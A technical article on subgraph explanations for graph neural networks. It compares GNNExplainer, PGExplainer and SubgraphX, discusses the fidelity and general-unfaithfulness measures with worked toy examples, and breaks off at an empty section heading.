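# Subgraph explanations for graph neural networks, and whether the subgraph reproduces the full model's output

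## Graph neural networks and how a subgraph is chosen as an explanation

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph consists of nodes, such as atoms or papers, and edges that join pairs of them, such as chemical bonds or citations. Researchers and companies use GNNs in fields such as drug design, recommendation and fraud detection. In many of these fields, a prediction alone is of limited use. For example, a chemist who learns that a compound is probably toxic will want to know which part of it causes the toxicity.

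A subgraph explanation identifies a small subset of the graph's edges, nodes or features as the reason for one prediction. If that subset is responsible for the prediction, the model should give much the same output when it runs on the subset alone. Used this way, the explanation is a surrogate, a function that stands in for the model near one input. It is an unusual surrogate because it is the same model run on less of the input.

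### From a graph to a prediction

Two matrices describe a graph of $m$ nodes. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers per node; for a molecule, the row might encode the type of atom. The $m \times m$ adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and 0s elsewhere.

A GNN processes a graph by message passing. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) breaks each layer into three operations. The first computes a message for each edge from the vectors of the two nodes it joins. The second combines all the messages that arrive at a node. The third, the update function, merges the result with the node's own vector to produce a new one. The next layer repeats this with the new vectors.

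In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common test case for explanation methods, all of this fits into one line. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, write the layer as

$$X_{l+1} = \sigma\left(D^{-1/2}\,\hat{A}\,D^{-1/2}\,X_l\,W_l\right), \qquad \hat{A} = A + I.$$

Here $X_0$ is the input $X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so the sum includes its old vector. $D$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees (the number of edges at each node, counting the added one), $W_l$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the sum for node *v*, the vector of neighbour *u* has weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$. If *v* has three neighbours and *u* has only *v*, the degrees are 4 and 2 and the weight is about 0.35. The weight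 of an edge depends on how many other edges its two nodes have, so "removing an edge" can mean more than one thing.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN) instead adds up the neighbours' vectors without scaling them and passes the sum through a small neural network. A graph attention network (GAT) computes the weight of each edge from the vectors at its two ends. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as learning how the messages are generated, whereas a GCN roughly takes a mean.

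Depth limits how far information can travel. After one layer, a node's vector depends on its direct neighbours. After two it depends on their neighbours as well, and after *L* layers on nodes up to *L* steps, or hops, away. Ying and colleagues call this region the node's computation graph and search for explanations only inside it, because nothing beyond it can send a message that arrives in time. In their experiments the region held fewer than 100 nodes. (With a GCN one small qualification applies: the degrees of nodes at the rim still count edges that lead out of the region.)

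What happens after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification the network assigns a class to each node, for instance a topic to each paper, from that node's final vector. In graph classification it assigns one class to the whole graph, so it must first pool the node vectors into one, usually by taking their mean or their maximum. Either way the network ends with one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_c$ into probabilities:

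$$P(Y=c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With two classes, logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. Raising the first logit to 4.6 raises its probability only to 0.99. A subgraph can therefore change the logits a lot while barely changing the probabilities, so anyone comparing its output with the full graph's has to specify whether they are using logits or probabilities.

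### GNNExplainer: a new mask for each prediction

Ying and colleagues start from information theory. They look for the subgraph $G_S$, with features $X_S$, that has the greatest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a distribution is. The trained model does not change during the search, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to find a subgraph on which the model's output is as certain as possible. Trying every subgraph is impractical, since a graph with only 30 edges has over a billion subsets of edges.

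GNNExplainer avoids this by using a soft mask, which scales each edge by a number between 0 and 1, instead of a hard mask, which either keeps or removes each edge.

1. Extract the computation graph, with adjacency matrix $A_c$ and features $X_c$, and record the class $\hat{y}$ that the model predicts.
2. Give every edge an adjustable number, collect these in a matrix $M$, and squeeze each into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$.
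3. Multiply $A_c$ entry by entry with the mask $\sigma(M)$, run the frozen model $\Phi$ on the result, and compute the loss $-\log P_\Phi(Y=\hat{y} \mid A_c \odot \sigma(M), X_c)$.
4. Add a penalty on the sum of the mask, which favours small explanations, and an entropy penalty, which pushes each entry towards 0 or 1.
5. Adjust $M$ by gradient descent for 100 to 300 rounds.
6. Drop the edges with low weights. For a node, keep the connected piece that contains it; for a whole graph, keep the largest connected piece.

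A second mask can select features at the same time. When this mask hides a feature, GNNExplainer replaces it with values drawn from the data instead of zeros, because zero may be meaningful.

Ying and colleagues set the size limit, $K_M$, to the size of the known answer on synthetic data and to 10 on real data. They are inconsistent about what $K_M$ means. The formal statement allows at most $K_M$ nodes, the next sentence refers to $K_M$ edges, and the extraction step uses the highest threshold that still leaves an explanation of at least size $K_M$. The method also replaces an average over many random subgraphs with a single run on an averaged mask, which is valid if the objective is convex, but for neural networks it is not. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their finding that the procedure often gives good explanations anyway.

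GNNExplainer's loss rewards a high probability for the predicted class, whether or not the subgraph reproduces the model's output on the full graph. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it reaches zero only when the probability is 1. Suppose that the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.70 on the full graph. A subgraph on which the model again gives 0.70 has a loss of 0.36, while one on which it gives 0.98 has a loss of 0.02. Gradient descent therefore favours the second, although its output differs from the output on the full graph by 0.28. Edges that lowered the probability of the predicted class are the obvious ones to drop, and the explanation then omits the evidence against that class. The original entropy objective is no closer to reproduction. Taken literally, it would be just as low for a subgraph on which the model is equally confident of a different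 class.

### PGExplainer: a network that produces the masks

GNNExplainer has to be trained again for each prediction it explains. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposed training a second, small network once and using it to score the edges of any graph. This method, PGExplainer, masks edges but not features.

The model first runs on the full graph and yields a final vector $z_i$ for each node. For each edge, the small network takes the vectors of the two end nodes and returns a score $\omega_{ij}$. In node classification it also takes the vector of the node under explanation, since the same edge may matter for one node and not for another. PGExplainer then draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and turns the score into a mask value:

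$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft the mask is. As it approaches zero, every value becomes 0 or 1, and the edge survives with probability $e^{\omega_{ij}}/(1+e^{\omega_{ij}})$. At higher temperatures the values lie in between, and gradients can flow back to the scores. The frozen GNN runs on several masked graphs drawn this way, and training adjusts the small network to reduce the loss

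$$-\sum_{c} P_\Phi(Y=c \mid G_o)\,\log P_\Phi(Y=c \mid \hat{G}_s),$$

averaged over the draws and summed over all the training graphs, where $G_o$ is the original graph and $\hat{G}_s$ a masked one. Penalties on size and entropy again favour small and decisive masks. To explain a prediction, PGExplainer ranks the edges by score and keeps the top *K*, where *K* is the number of edges in the known answer for synthetic data and 10 for molecules. Luo and colleagues also describe a budget term that costs nothing until the mask exceeds a chosen size, but they left it out of their main experiments.

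This loss compares the whole output distributions for the full graph and the subgraph, and it is lowest when they match. If a two-class model gives 0.70 on the full graph, the PGExplainer loss is 0.61 for a subgraph that gives 0.70 and 1.19 for one that gives 0.98. The GNNExplainer loss is lower for the second subgraph. This difference is easy to miss because both papers present their objective as mutual information. It matters most when the model is unsure of its prediction. When the original probability is close to 1, the two losses are nearly equal.

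Speed was the main selling point. In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, a later journal version, Luo, Zhao and colleagues report 80 milliseconds per explanation on a synthetic graph-classification task, against 935 for GNNExplainer, and a speedup of up to 108 times on other data. Those figures exclude the time to train the small network. With training included, the time on the synthetic task was about ten seconds.

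### From a soft mask to a hard subgraph

Both methods minimise the loss for a soft mask, under which every edge still carries some fraction of its message, but they give the user a hard subgraph on which the optimiser may never have run the model. The mask and the subgraph can differ widely. Luo and colleagues lowered the temperature in training from 5 to only 2, because they found that relatively high values worked well. At a temperature of 2, an edge with a score of 4, which a hard draw would keep 98 per cent of the time, gets a typical weight of only 0.88. An edge with a score of 0 gets a weight between 0.37 and 0.63 in half of the draws, so it is almost always partly present.

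Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that most explanation methods score every edge and need a threshold to produce a subgraph. One can fix the number of edges, as PGExplainer does, or fix the threshold. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) fixes the threshold at 0.5 and reports separate scores for the hard masks. Reporting these separately is good practice because a result for a soft mask does not carry over to the subgraph that someone will look at.

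### SubgraphX: a search over connected subgraphs

SubgraphX, a method by Yuan and colleagues, works with hard subgraphs from the start. Yuan and colleagues object to edge masks because the top-scoring edges may be scattered across the graph, and because the importance of a group of nodes is not the sum of its members' importance.

The method builds a search tree whose root is the full graph, or the computation graph if the task is to classify a node. Each step down the tree deletes one node and its edges, and if this disconnects the graph, the method keeps only the largest connected piece. To save time, the search considers only 12 candidates for deletion at each step, either those with the fewest edges or those with the most. A path ends when the subgraph is reduced to a set number of nodes, $N_{\min}$, which despite its name is an upper limit on the size of the explanation.

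SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which sequences of deletions to follow. At each step, it picks the deletion with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the average score of the subgraphs that earlier passes reached through that deletion. The second is a bonus that is larger for deletions with a high immediate score and few visits so far. After 20 passes, SubgraphX returns the highest-scoring subgraph among those where the passes ended.

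The score is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player, and every other node within *L* hops of it counts as another. If $P$ is the set of players and $f$ the model's probability for the predicted class, the value is

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

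If the players are added one at a time in random order, the Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when the subgraph is added to the group $S$ of players before it. Computing this value exactly took more than ten hours in a test on small molecules, so SubgraphX averages over 100 sampled groups $S$. It represents an absent node by setting the node's features to zero and leaving the edges in place, on the grounds that graphs are very sensitive to structural changes.

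A simpler way to score a candidate subgraph is to run the model on it alone and take the probability of the predicted class. Yuan and colleagues tested this score as a baseline and argue that it misses interactions between the subgraph and its surroundings. The Shapley value captures those interactions but is less directly linked to the full model's output. It averages the subgraph's contribution over every context, from the subgraph alone to the subgraph with everything else present, so a high value does not imply that the subgraph alone gives the same output as the whole graph.

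On 50 molecules of about 25 atoms each, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per graph, GNNExplainer 16 seconds, and PGExplainer 0.02 seconds after six minutes of training. Removing the SubgraphX explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 and 0.18 for the other two. The comparison somewhat favors SubgraphX because it removes nodes by zeroing their features, as SubgraphX does when computing its own score. It also measures the effect of removing the explanation, whereas GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for subgraphs that preserve the prediction when kept.

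### Sufficiency and necessity

Keeping and taking away correspond to the two standard measures of a subgraph explanation. Let $G_i$ be one of $N$ graphs, $S_i$ its explanation, $y_i$ the class that the model predicts on the full graph, and $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ the probability of that class. Then

$$\text{Fid-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\bigr], \qquad \text{Fid+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\bigr].$$

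Fid- measures how far the output falls when only the explanation remains. A small fall is better because it means the explanation is close to sufficient for the output. Fid+ measures necessity by removing the explanation and keeping the rest of the graph, so a larger fall in the output is better.

Suppose the model gives a molecule a probability of 0.90 of being mutagenic. It gives 0.85 on the explanation alone and 0.30 on the molecule without the explanation. Fid- is then 0.05 and Fid+ is 0.60, which are both good scores. If the model had instead given 0.99 on the explanation alone, Fid- would be −0.09. If lower scores were always ranked as better, this would be an improvement, even though 0.99 is further than 0.85 from the original output. When the aim is to reproduce the model's output, the target for Fid- is zero. Averaging Fid- across molecules can hide errors, because falls of 0.09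 and rises of 0.09 cancel out.

Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Consider a made-up molecule with two identical chemical groups, either of which is enough to raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.90. An explanation consisting of one group is perfectly sufficient, with a Fid- of 0. It is not necessary, because the other group keeps the probability at 0.90 when the first is removed, so Fid+ is also 0. The group's Shapley value is 0.30, the average of the 0.60 it adds when included before the other group and the 0 it adds when included after. A single edge of a ring can be necessary without being sufficient, because deleting it may destroy the pattern that the model uses, but the edge alone does not form that pattern.

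Many papers treat a high Fid+ as the mark of a necessary explanation and a low Fid- as the mark of a sufficient one. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) gives the ideal values as close to 1 for Fid+ and close to 0 for Fid-. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) still uses the same signs, which it credits to an evaluation framework called GraphFramEx. Without the plus or minus, however, "fidelity" is ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues and Li and colleagues use it for the fall when the subgraph is removed, so higher is better, while Kakkad and colleagues use it for the fall when only the subgraph remains, which should be low. Li and colleagues also define an "inverse fidelity", the accuracy on explanations minus the accuracy on full graphs, which is Fid- with its sign reversed. *BAGEL* (2022),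 a benchmark, uses "comprehensiveness" for the removal measure and "sufficiency" for the measure that keeps only the subgraph.

Papers also differ in how they measure the change in output and how they remove part of a graph. Some check only whether the predicted label is correct, so a drop in its probability from 0.90 to 0.55 in a two-class problem counts as no change. The 2026 framework keeps every edge, shuffles the features of the masked nodes within the graph, and averages over ten shuffles. Any of these removal methods may also produce a graph unlike those in the training data, which makes the model's output hard to interpret.

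Explanations of different sizes are also hard to compare, because a larger one is usually more sufficient, and the whole graph is trivially so. Researchers therefore compare methods at equal sparsity, the fraction of the graph that the explanation leaves out. Li and colleagues observe that even this is not quite fair, because removing half the edges may not affect a node with a large neighbourhood but may greatly affect one with a small neighbourhood.

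### The recurring datasets

Four datasets turn up again and again in this literature.

- BA-Shapes is a single synthetic graph for node classification. It joins 80 five-node "houses" to a random network of 300 nodes and adds some random edges; the classes are the top, middle and bottom of a house, and everything else.
- BA-2Motifs is a synthetic set of 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each. Half contain a house and half a five-node ring, and the label records which.
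- MUTAG consists of molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium.
- Cora is a network of 2,708 machine-learning papers joined by citations. The features record which words a paper contains, and the task is to predict which of seven topics it belongs to.

In the two synthetic datasets, the house or ring serves as the known answer, while Cora has no known answer. MUTAG falls in between, and its results need careful reading, partly because the name covers two collections. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues used one with 4,337 molecules, while Yuan and colleagues used one with 188. They also differ on the right answer. Luo and colleagues count the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂ as correct and fault GNNExplainer for including carbon rings, which also occur in harmless molecules, but Yuan and colleagues count it as a success when SubgraphX picks out the carbon rings.

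## The subgraph as a nonlinear surrogate

Fid- compares the model's output on the whole graph with its output on the subgraph, which is a single pair of inputs. Some users may need to compare more than that. For example, a chemist who plans to modify a molecule would like to know whether a small change to the highlighted fragment affects the model's output in the same way as the same change made in the whole molecule. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure this.

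They treat a subgraph explanation as a function. Let $F(X,A)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts at the node under explanation, and let $M_X$ and $M_A$ be the masks that select features and edges. The surrogate is

$$p(X,A) = F(X_s, A_s), \qquad X_s = M_X \odot X,\quad A_s = M_A \odot A.$$

Wang and colleagues describe $p$ as the original network with one extra layer at the bottom, which removes some features and edges before the rest of the network runs. Unlike a picture of a subgraph, $p$ gives an output for any graph on the same nodes, so one can change an edge weight slightly and compute the new output. The mask has to stay the same throughout, because running GNNExplainer again on the changed graph might produce a different mask, and therefore a different surrogate.

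"Surrogate" more often means a simpler model that imitates the original. *Distill n' Explain* (2023), for instance, trains a simple model to reproduce a GNN's outputs and then explains the simple model. The paper gives bounds on how unfaithful the explanation can be to the original GNN, provided the imitation error is small. A subgraph surrogate involves no imitation and is as nonlinear as the GNN.

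$F$ is the score of one class only, so it can be the same on the subgraph and the full graph even when the rest of the output differs. Suppose that the logits are 2.2 and 0 on the full graph, and 2.2 and 3 on the subgraph. The score of the originally predicted class is unchanged, but its probability drops from 0.90 to 0.31 and the prediction flips.

### General unfaithfulness

To compare $p$ with $F$ around an input, Wang and colleagues draw random perturbations $\epsilon_X$ of the features and $\epsilon_A$ of the edge weights. They define the general unfaithfulness of $p$ as

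$$\Delta(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon_X,\epsilon_A}\Bigl[\bigl(p(X,A) - p(X-\epsilon_X, A-\epsilon_A)\bigr) - \bigl(F(X,A) - F(X-\epsilon_X, A-\epsilon_A)\bigr)\Bigr]^2,$$

where the square is inside the expectation. The first pair of terms is the change in the surrogate's output, and the second is the change in the model's. If a perturbation lowers the model's score by 0.5 and the surrogate's by 0.2, it adds a squared gap of 0.09 to the average. A value of zero means that the two outputs change by the same amount under every perturbation that can occur.

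The distribution determines how large a neighbourhood the comparison covers. Wang and colleagues use two distributions for edges. One shifts each edge weight by a random amount between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ and resets negative weights to zero. The other deletes each edge with probability $\sigma$. Shifting requires fractional edge weights, which common GNN software accepts.

The definition extends an earlier measure for feature attributions, which are explanations that give each input feature an importance score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined the infidelity of a vector of scores $\Phi$ as

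$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation of the input $x$, and $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the change in output that the scores predict. Yeh and colleagues mention that an explanation could instead be required to capture the function's values, but they choose differences. Wang and colleagues also argue for differences, because a local surrogate is meant to show how the model changes nearby, so one may as well approximate that change directly. They contrast this with LIME, which fits a sparse linear model whose outputs, and not only the changes in them, should be close to the original model's.

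The consequences are easier to see in terms of the gap between the model and the surrogate, $G = F - p$. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\Delta(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[G(X,A) - G(X-\epsilon_X,A-\epsilon_A)\bigr]^2,$$

again with the square inside. General unfaithfulness thus measures how much the gap varies around the input, whatever its size. If the surrogate's output were 5 above the model's on every graph, the gap would be $-5$ everywhere and $\Delta$ would be zero. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a closely related statement for explanations that match gradients: a perfect match throughout a neighbourhood determines the surrogate only up to an added constant.

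The measure also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the model's logits by 10 leaves every predicted class unchanged but multiplies $\Delta$ by 100. So a lower $\Delta$ for one model does not necessarily mean that its explanations are better than another model's.

### Gradient attributions are linear surrogates

If $p$ is linear, it multiplies each feature and edge weight by an importance score and adds up the results. The change in $p$ is then the sum of each score times its perturbation, and general unfaithfulness reduces to infidelity. This is how gradient attributions fit into the same framework as subgraphs.

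A saliency map uses the gradient of $F$ at the input as its scores. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a graph with all edge weights at zero, to the input. Han and colleagues show that these two methods and six others, including LIME, all amount to fitting a linear function near the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. The saliency map corresponds to a vanishingly small neighbourhood, and Yeh and colleagues obtain the same limit by perturbing one feature at a time by ever smaller amounts.

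For any given distribution of perturbations, one can also compute the linear scores with the lowest possible unfaithfulness. Writing $\epsilon$ for all the perturbations together and $\delta F$ for the resulting change in the model's output, they are

$$\Phi^{*} = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\epsilon^{\top}]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\,\delta F],$$

provided that the inverse exists. This is ordinary least squares, with the perturbations as the predictors and the change in output as the quantity to predict.

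Even the best linear edge scores can fail to reproduce the model's output. Suppose the model's score is $F = 2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of two edges, both equal to 1. The gradient is 2 for each edge. It correctly predicts that deleting either edge lowers the score by 2, but it predicts a fall of 4 when both are deleted, although the score can only fall from 2 to 0. If each edge is deleted with probability 0.5, the gradient has an unfaithfulness of 1. Least squares gives each edge a score of 4/3, which is wrong for one deletion and for two, but lowers the unfaithfulness to 1/3, the minimum for linear edge scores. The subgraph that keeps both edges has an unfaithfulness of zero because it retains the product $ab$.

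### Linear in the features, polynomial in the edges

Products of this kind arise from stacking layers. Wang and colleagues state in Proposition 3.2 of their paper that a convolutional GNN with ReLUs is locally linear in the node features when the graph is fixed, but that when the features are fixed, it is locally linear in the edges only if it has a single graph convolution layer.

The proof looks at regions of the input space in which no ReLU switches on or off. Within such a region, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so it acts as multiplication by 1 or 0. A two-layer network becomes

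$$F(X,A) = \Lambda_1\bigl(N(A)\,\Lambda_0(N(A)\,X\,W_0)\,W_1\bigr),$$

where $\Lambda_0$ and $\Lambda_1$ hold the ones and zeros, and $N(A)$ is the normalised adjacency matrix $D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}$. The features $X$ appear once, so the expression is linear in them. The matrix $N(A)$ appears twice. With $M$ layers it appears $M$ times, and the output contains products of up to $M$ of its entries.

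A small example shows where the products come from. Let node *u* have an edge of weight $a$ to node *w*, and let *w* have an edge of weight $b$ to the target *v*. Suppose each layer sums the incoming messages, with trained weights of 1, no self-connections and every ReLU active. After one layer, *w* holds $a x_u + b x_v$. After two, *v* holds $b$ times that, or $ab\,x_u + b^2 x_v$. If $x_u = 2$ and $x_v = 0$, the result is $2ab$. The message from *u* reaches *v* only if both edges are present, so the effect of each edge depends on the weight of the other.

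Several groups have found the same structure while developing other explanation methods. In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) prove that a GNN with $T$ layers is piecewise a polynomial of order $T$ in its connectivity matrix, if the remaining operations are piecewise linear and have no constant terms. Halving every entry of that matrix in such a network with three layers divides the output by eight. Schnake and colleagues therefore assign importance to walks, the sequences of edges that a message follows through the layers, rather than to single edges.

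*GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) expands the output into products and divides each product among its factors. In its example, a term $10A_{11}A_{12}A_{23}$ with all three edges present gives each edge a score of 10/3. These scores add up to the term's value of 10, but they do not predict the effect of removing a single edge, which reduces the whole term to zero. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) avoids splitting such terms by grouping edges that act jointly into units and searching for a subgraph made of those units.

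Even without activation functions such as ReLUs, a GNN can be nonlinear in the weights of its input edges, because every layer uses the same edges (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*). If each layer of such a network has its own copy of the graph, the output is linear in each copy separately. Deleting an edge from one layer's copy then changes the output by exactly the gradient for that edge and layer. The nonlinearity returns when the copies have to change together, as they do when an edge is deleted from the input graph.

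The linear part of the proposition has limited practical use for features, because it holds only inside a region where no ReLU switches. Wang and colleagues note that these regions are usually tiny unless training has made the model robust. They go further for edges, recommending nonlinear surrogates and building one from powers of the adjacency matrix.

### The one-layer case needs fixed degrees

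In their proof, Wang and colleagues treat a one-layer network, $\text{ReLU}(N(A)XW)$, as piecewise linear in $A$ because the ReLU is piecewise linear. They overlook the normalisation. $N(A)$ contains the degrees, which are sums of edge weights, so it is not linear in $A$.

Consider two nodes *u* and *v* with one edge of weight $a$ between them. Counting self-connections, both have degree $1+a$. If $x_v = 0$, $x_u = 1$ and the trained weight is 1, a single GCN layer gives *v* the value

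$$\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The output is 0.50 at $a=1$, 0.33 at $a=0.5$ and 0 at $a=0$, whereas a straight line between the endpoints would give 0.25 at $a=0.5$. The gradient at $a=1$ is 0.25, so a saliency map predicts that deleting the edge will lower the output by 0.25, but deleting it actually lowers the output by 0.50.

The one-layer claim does hold if the degrees stay at their original values. The output is then $a/2$, and the gradient of 0.50 predicts the effect of the deletion exactly. The claim also holds for layers that sum messages without scaling them, the setting He and colleagues analyse. A GCN's output is piecewise polynomial in the entries of the normalised matrix, and Schnake and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both write their expansions for GCNs in that form. As a function of the original edge weights, the output also involves division and square roots, so the case for a nonlinear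 surrogate is stronger than Wang and colleagues claim. Whether deleting an edge should also change the degrees is a separate choice that has its own effects.

### A lower bound from Jensen's inequality

Proposition 3.3 gives a lower bound on the unfaithfulness of a subgraph. Let $C = F(X_s,A_s) - F(X,A)$ be the change in output that results from replacing the full graph with the subgraph. Write $F'$ and $p'$ for the model's and the surrogate's outputs on the perturbed graph. The quantity inside the square in the definition is

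$$Z = \bigl(F(X_s,A_s) - p'\bigr) - \bigl(F(X,A) - F'\bigr) = C + F' - p'.$$

Jensen's inequality, applied to the square, states that the mean of $Z^2$ is at least the square of the mean of $Z$. Therefore

$$\Delta(p) \;\ge\; \bigl[\,C + \mathbb{E}F' - \mathbb{E}p'\,\bigr]^2.$$

For any random quantity $Z$, $\mathbb{E}[Z^2] = (\mathbb{E}Z)^2 + \text{Var}(Z)$, so the lower bound falls short of the true value by exactly the variance of $Z$. The bound is tight when every perturbation produces the same mismatch between the two changes. When mismatches in opposite directions cancel on average, the bound can be zero even if the individual mismatches are large.

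The bound does not prove that a subgraph with a different output must be unfaithful, because the other two terms in the bound can cancel $C$. Suppose the subgraph lowers the output by 0.5 on the original graph and by an average of 0.5 on the perturbed graphs. Then $C = -0.5$, the difference of the two averages is $+0.5$, and the bound is zero.

### Does the output have to stay the same?

Wang and colleagues nevertheless state that a faithful subgraph "must not change the model's output". They add that existing methods usually do not guarantee this, and cite GNNExplainer's objective, which raises the probability of the predicted class regardless of what that probability was on the full graph. This is a sound criticism of how well these methods reproduce the output, but by Wang and colleagues' own definition, an unchanged output is neither sufficient for faithfulness nor, in general, necessary.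 Two toy models show why. In each, the score is a direct function of the edge weights, which all equal 1, and the mask acts after the perturbation.

In the first, the score is

$$F = 2ab + c - d.$$

Edge $c$ is evidence for the class, and edge $d$ is equally strong evidence against it. The full graph and the subgraph that keeps only $a$ and $b$ both score 2, so the subgraph reproduces the output exactly. Each edge is then deleted independently with probability 0.5. Any change in $a$ or $b$ affects the surrogate, $p = 2ab$, exactly as it affects the model. The gap between the model and the surrogate is $G = c - d$, which is 0 on the original graph. It stays at 0 if both or neither of $c$ and $d$ are deleted, and moves to 1 or $-1$ if only one is. That happens half the time, so general unfaithfulness is 0.5. The positive and negative gaps average to 0, so the bound from Proposition 3.3 is 0.

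The second score is

$$F = 2ab + \min(g, 0.5).$$

A network can compute the last term with one ReLU, as $0.5 - \text{ReLU}(0.5 - g)$. The contribution of edge $g$ has levelled off at 0.5, so small changes in its weight don't affect the output. Removing $g$ lowers the output from 2.5 to 2. If the perturbations are smaller than 0.5, the weight of $g$ never falls below 0.5, so the gap stays at 0.5 and general unfaithfulness is exactly 0. The subgraph therefore responds to these perturbations exactly as the full model does, even though its score is 0.5 lower.

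The second result changes with larger perturbations. Deleting each edge with probability 0.5 removes $g$ half the time. The gap drops from 0.5 to 0 in those cases, and unfaithfulness rises to 0.125. In general, when a perturbation deletes exactly the edges that the mask removes, the model's output changes by $C$ but the surrogate's does not, because those edges were already missing from its input. If this perturbation has probability $q$, then $\Delta(p) \ge qC^2$. So Wang and colleagues' claim is true for neighbourhoods that include such a deletion and false for neighbourhoods of small changes.

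Even where the claim is true, the effect can be too small to notice. Suppose the mask removes 20 edges, and the score falls by 1 only when all 20 are absent. Random perturbation that deletes each edge with probability 0.5 removes all 20 only about once in a million draws, so unfaithfulness is about 0.000001. An estimate from 500 random perturbations, the number Wang and colleagues used per node in their main tests, would almost certainly be zero.

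Fidelity, the difference in output between the graph and its subgraph, corresponds to the special case of general faithfulness in which the neighbourhood contains one perturbation, the deletion of exactly the removed edges. General unfaithfulness is then $C^2$, which for a single graph is the square of the fall that Fid- measures, if $F$ is a probability. Wang and colleagues instead give the special case as a neighbourhood containing only the input itself, but every surrogate would then have a perfect score, because both changes are zero when there is no perturbation.

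### The two kinds of match in other settings

The difference between matching outputs and matching changes also arises outside graphs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four binary features in which infidelity and sufficiency rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The model's score is 20 with all features present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation that assigns these numbers to the features has an infidelity of 0, but its top two features alone yield a model score of only 1. A second explanation, which assigns 2, 4, 3 and 1, has an infidelity of 25.5, but its top two features alone yield a model score of 7.

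Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling a subgraph explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying the claim being made. The claim could be that the highlighted subgraph is enough to produce the score, or that the model responds to changes as it would if the subgraph were the whole input. In the toy models, either claim can be true while the other is false.

An explanation can account for the output exactly and still mislead readers about how the output would change if the input changed. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) replaces the usual layers of a GNN with a type of unit that lets the prediction be written as $W^{*}(X,A)\,x$, where $x$ lists all the node features. Each feature receives a contribution, and the contributions sum exactly to the prediction. But the matrix $W^{*}$ depends on the input. For example, a single unit with exponent $B = 2$, weight vector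 $(1,0)$ and input $(3,4)$ outputs $x_1^2/\lVert x\rVert = 1.8$. The decomposition is $0.6 \times 3 + 0 \times 4$, so the second feature contributes nothing. But the gradient is about $(0.98, -0.29)$, so raising the second feature would lower the output.

Only experiments can show how often a surrogate fits a model's outputs well but fits changes in those outputs poorly. There is some evidence from optimisation, where an algorithm may use a small neural network in place of a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) compares networks trained only on the function's values with networks also trained on its gradients, on 117 problem instances. When the algorithm checked the networks' proposed steps against the true function, it accepted 15 per cent of steps from the networks trained only on values and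 70 per cent from those also trained on gradients. This setting is far from GNNs, and these surrogates are the kind that learn to imitate a function, but here fitting the values alone was a poor way to learn the direction of change.

### Perturbing before or after the mask

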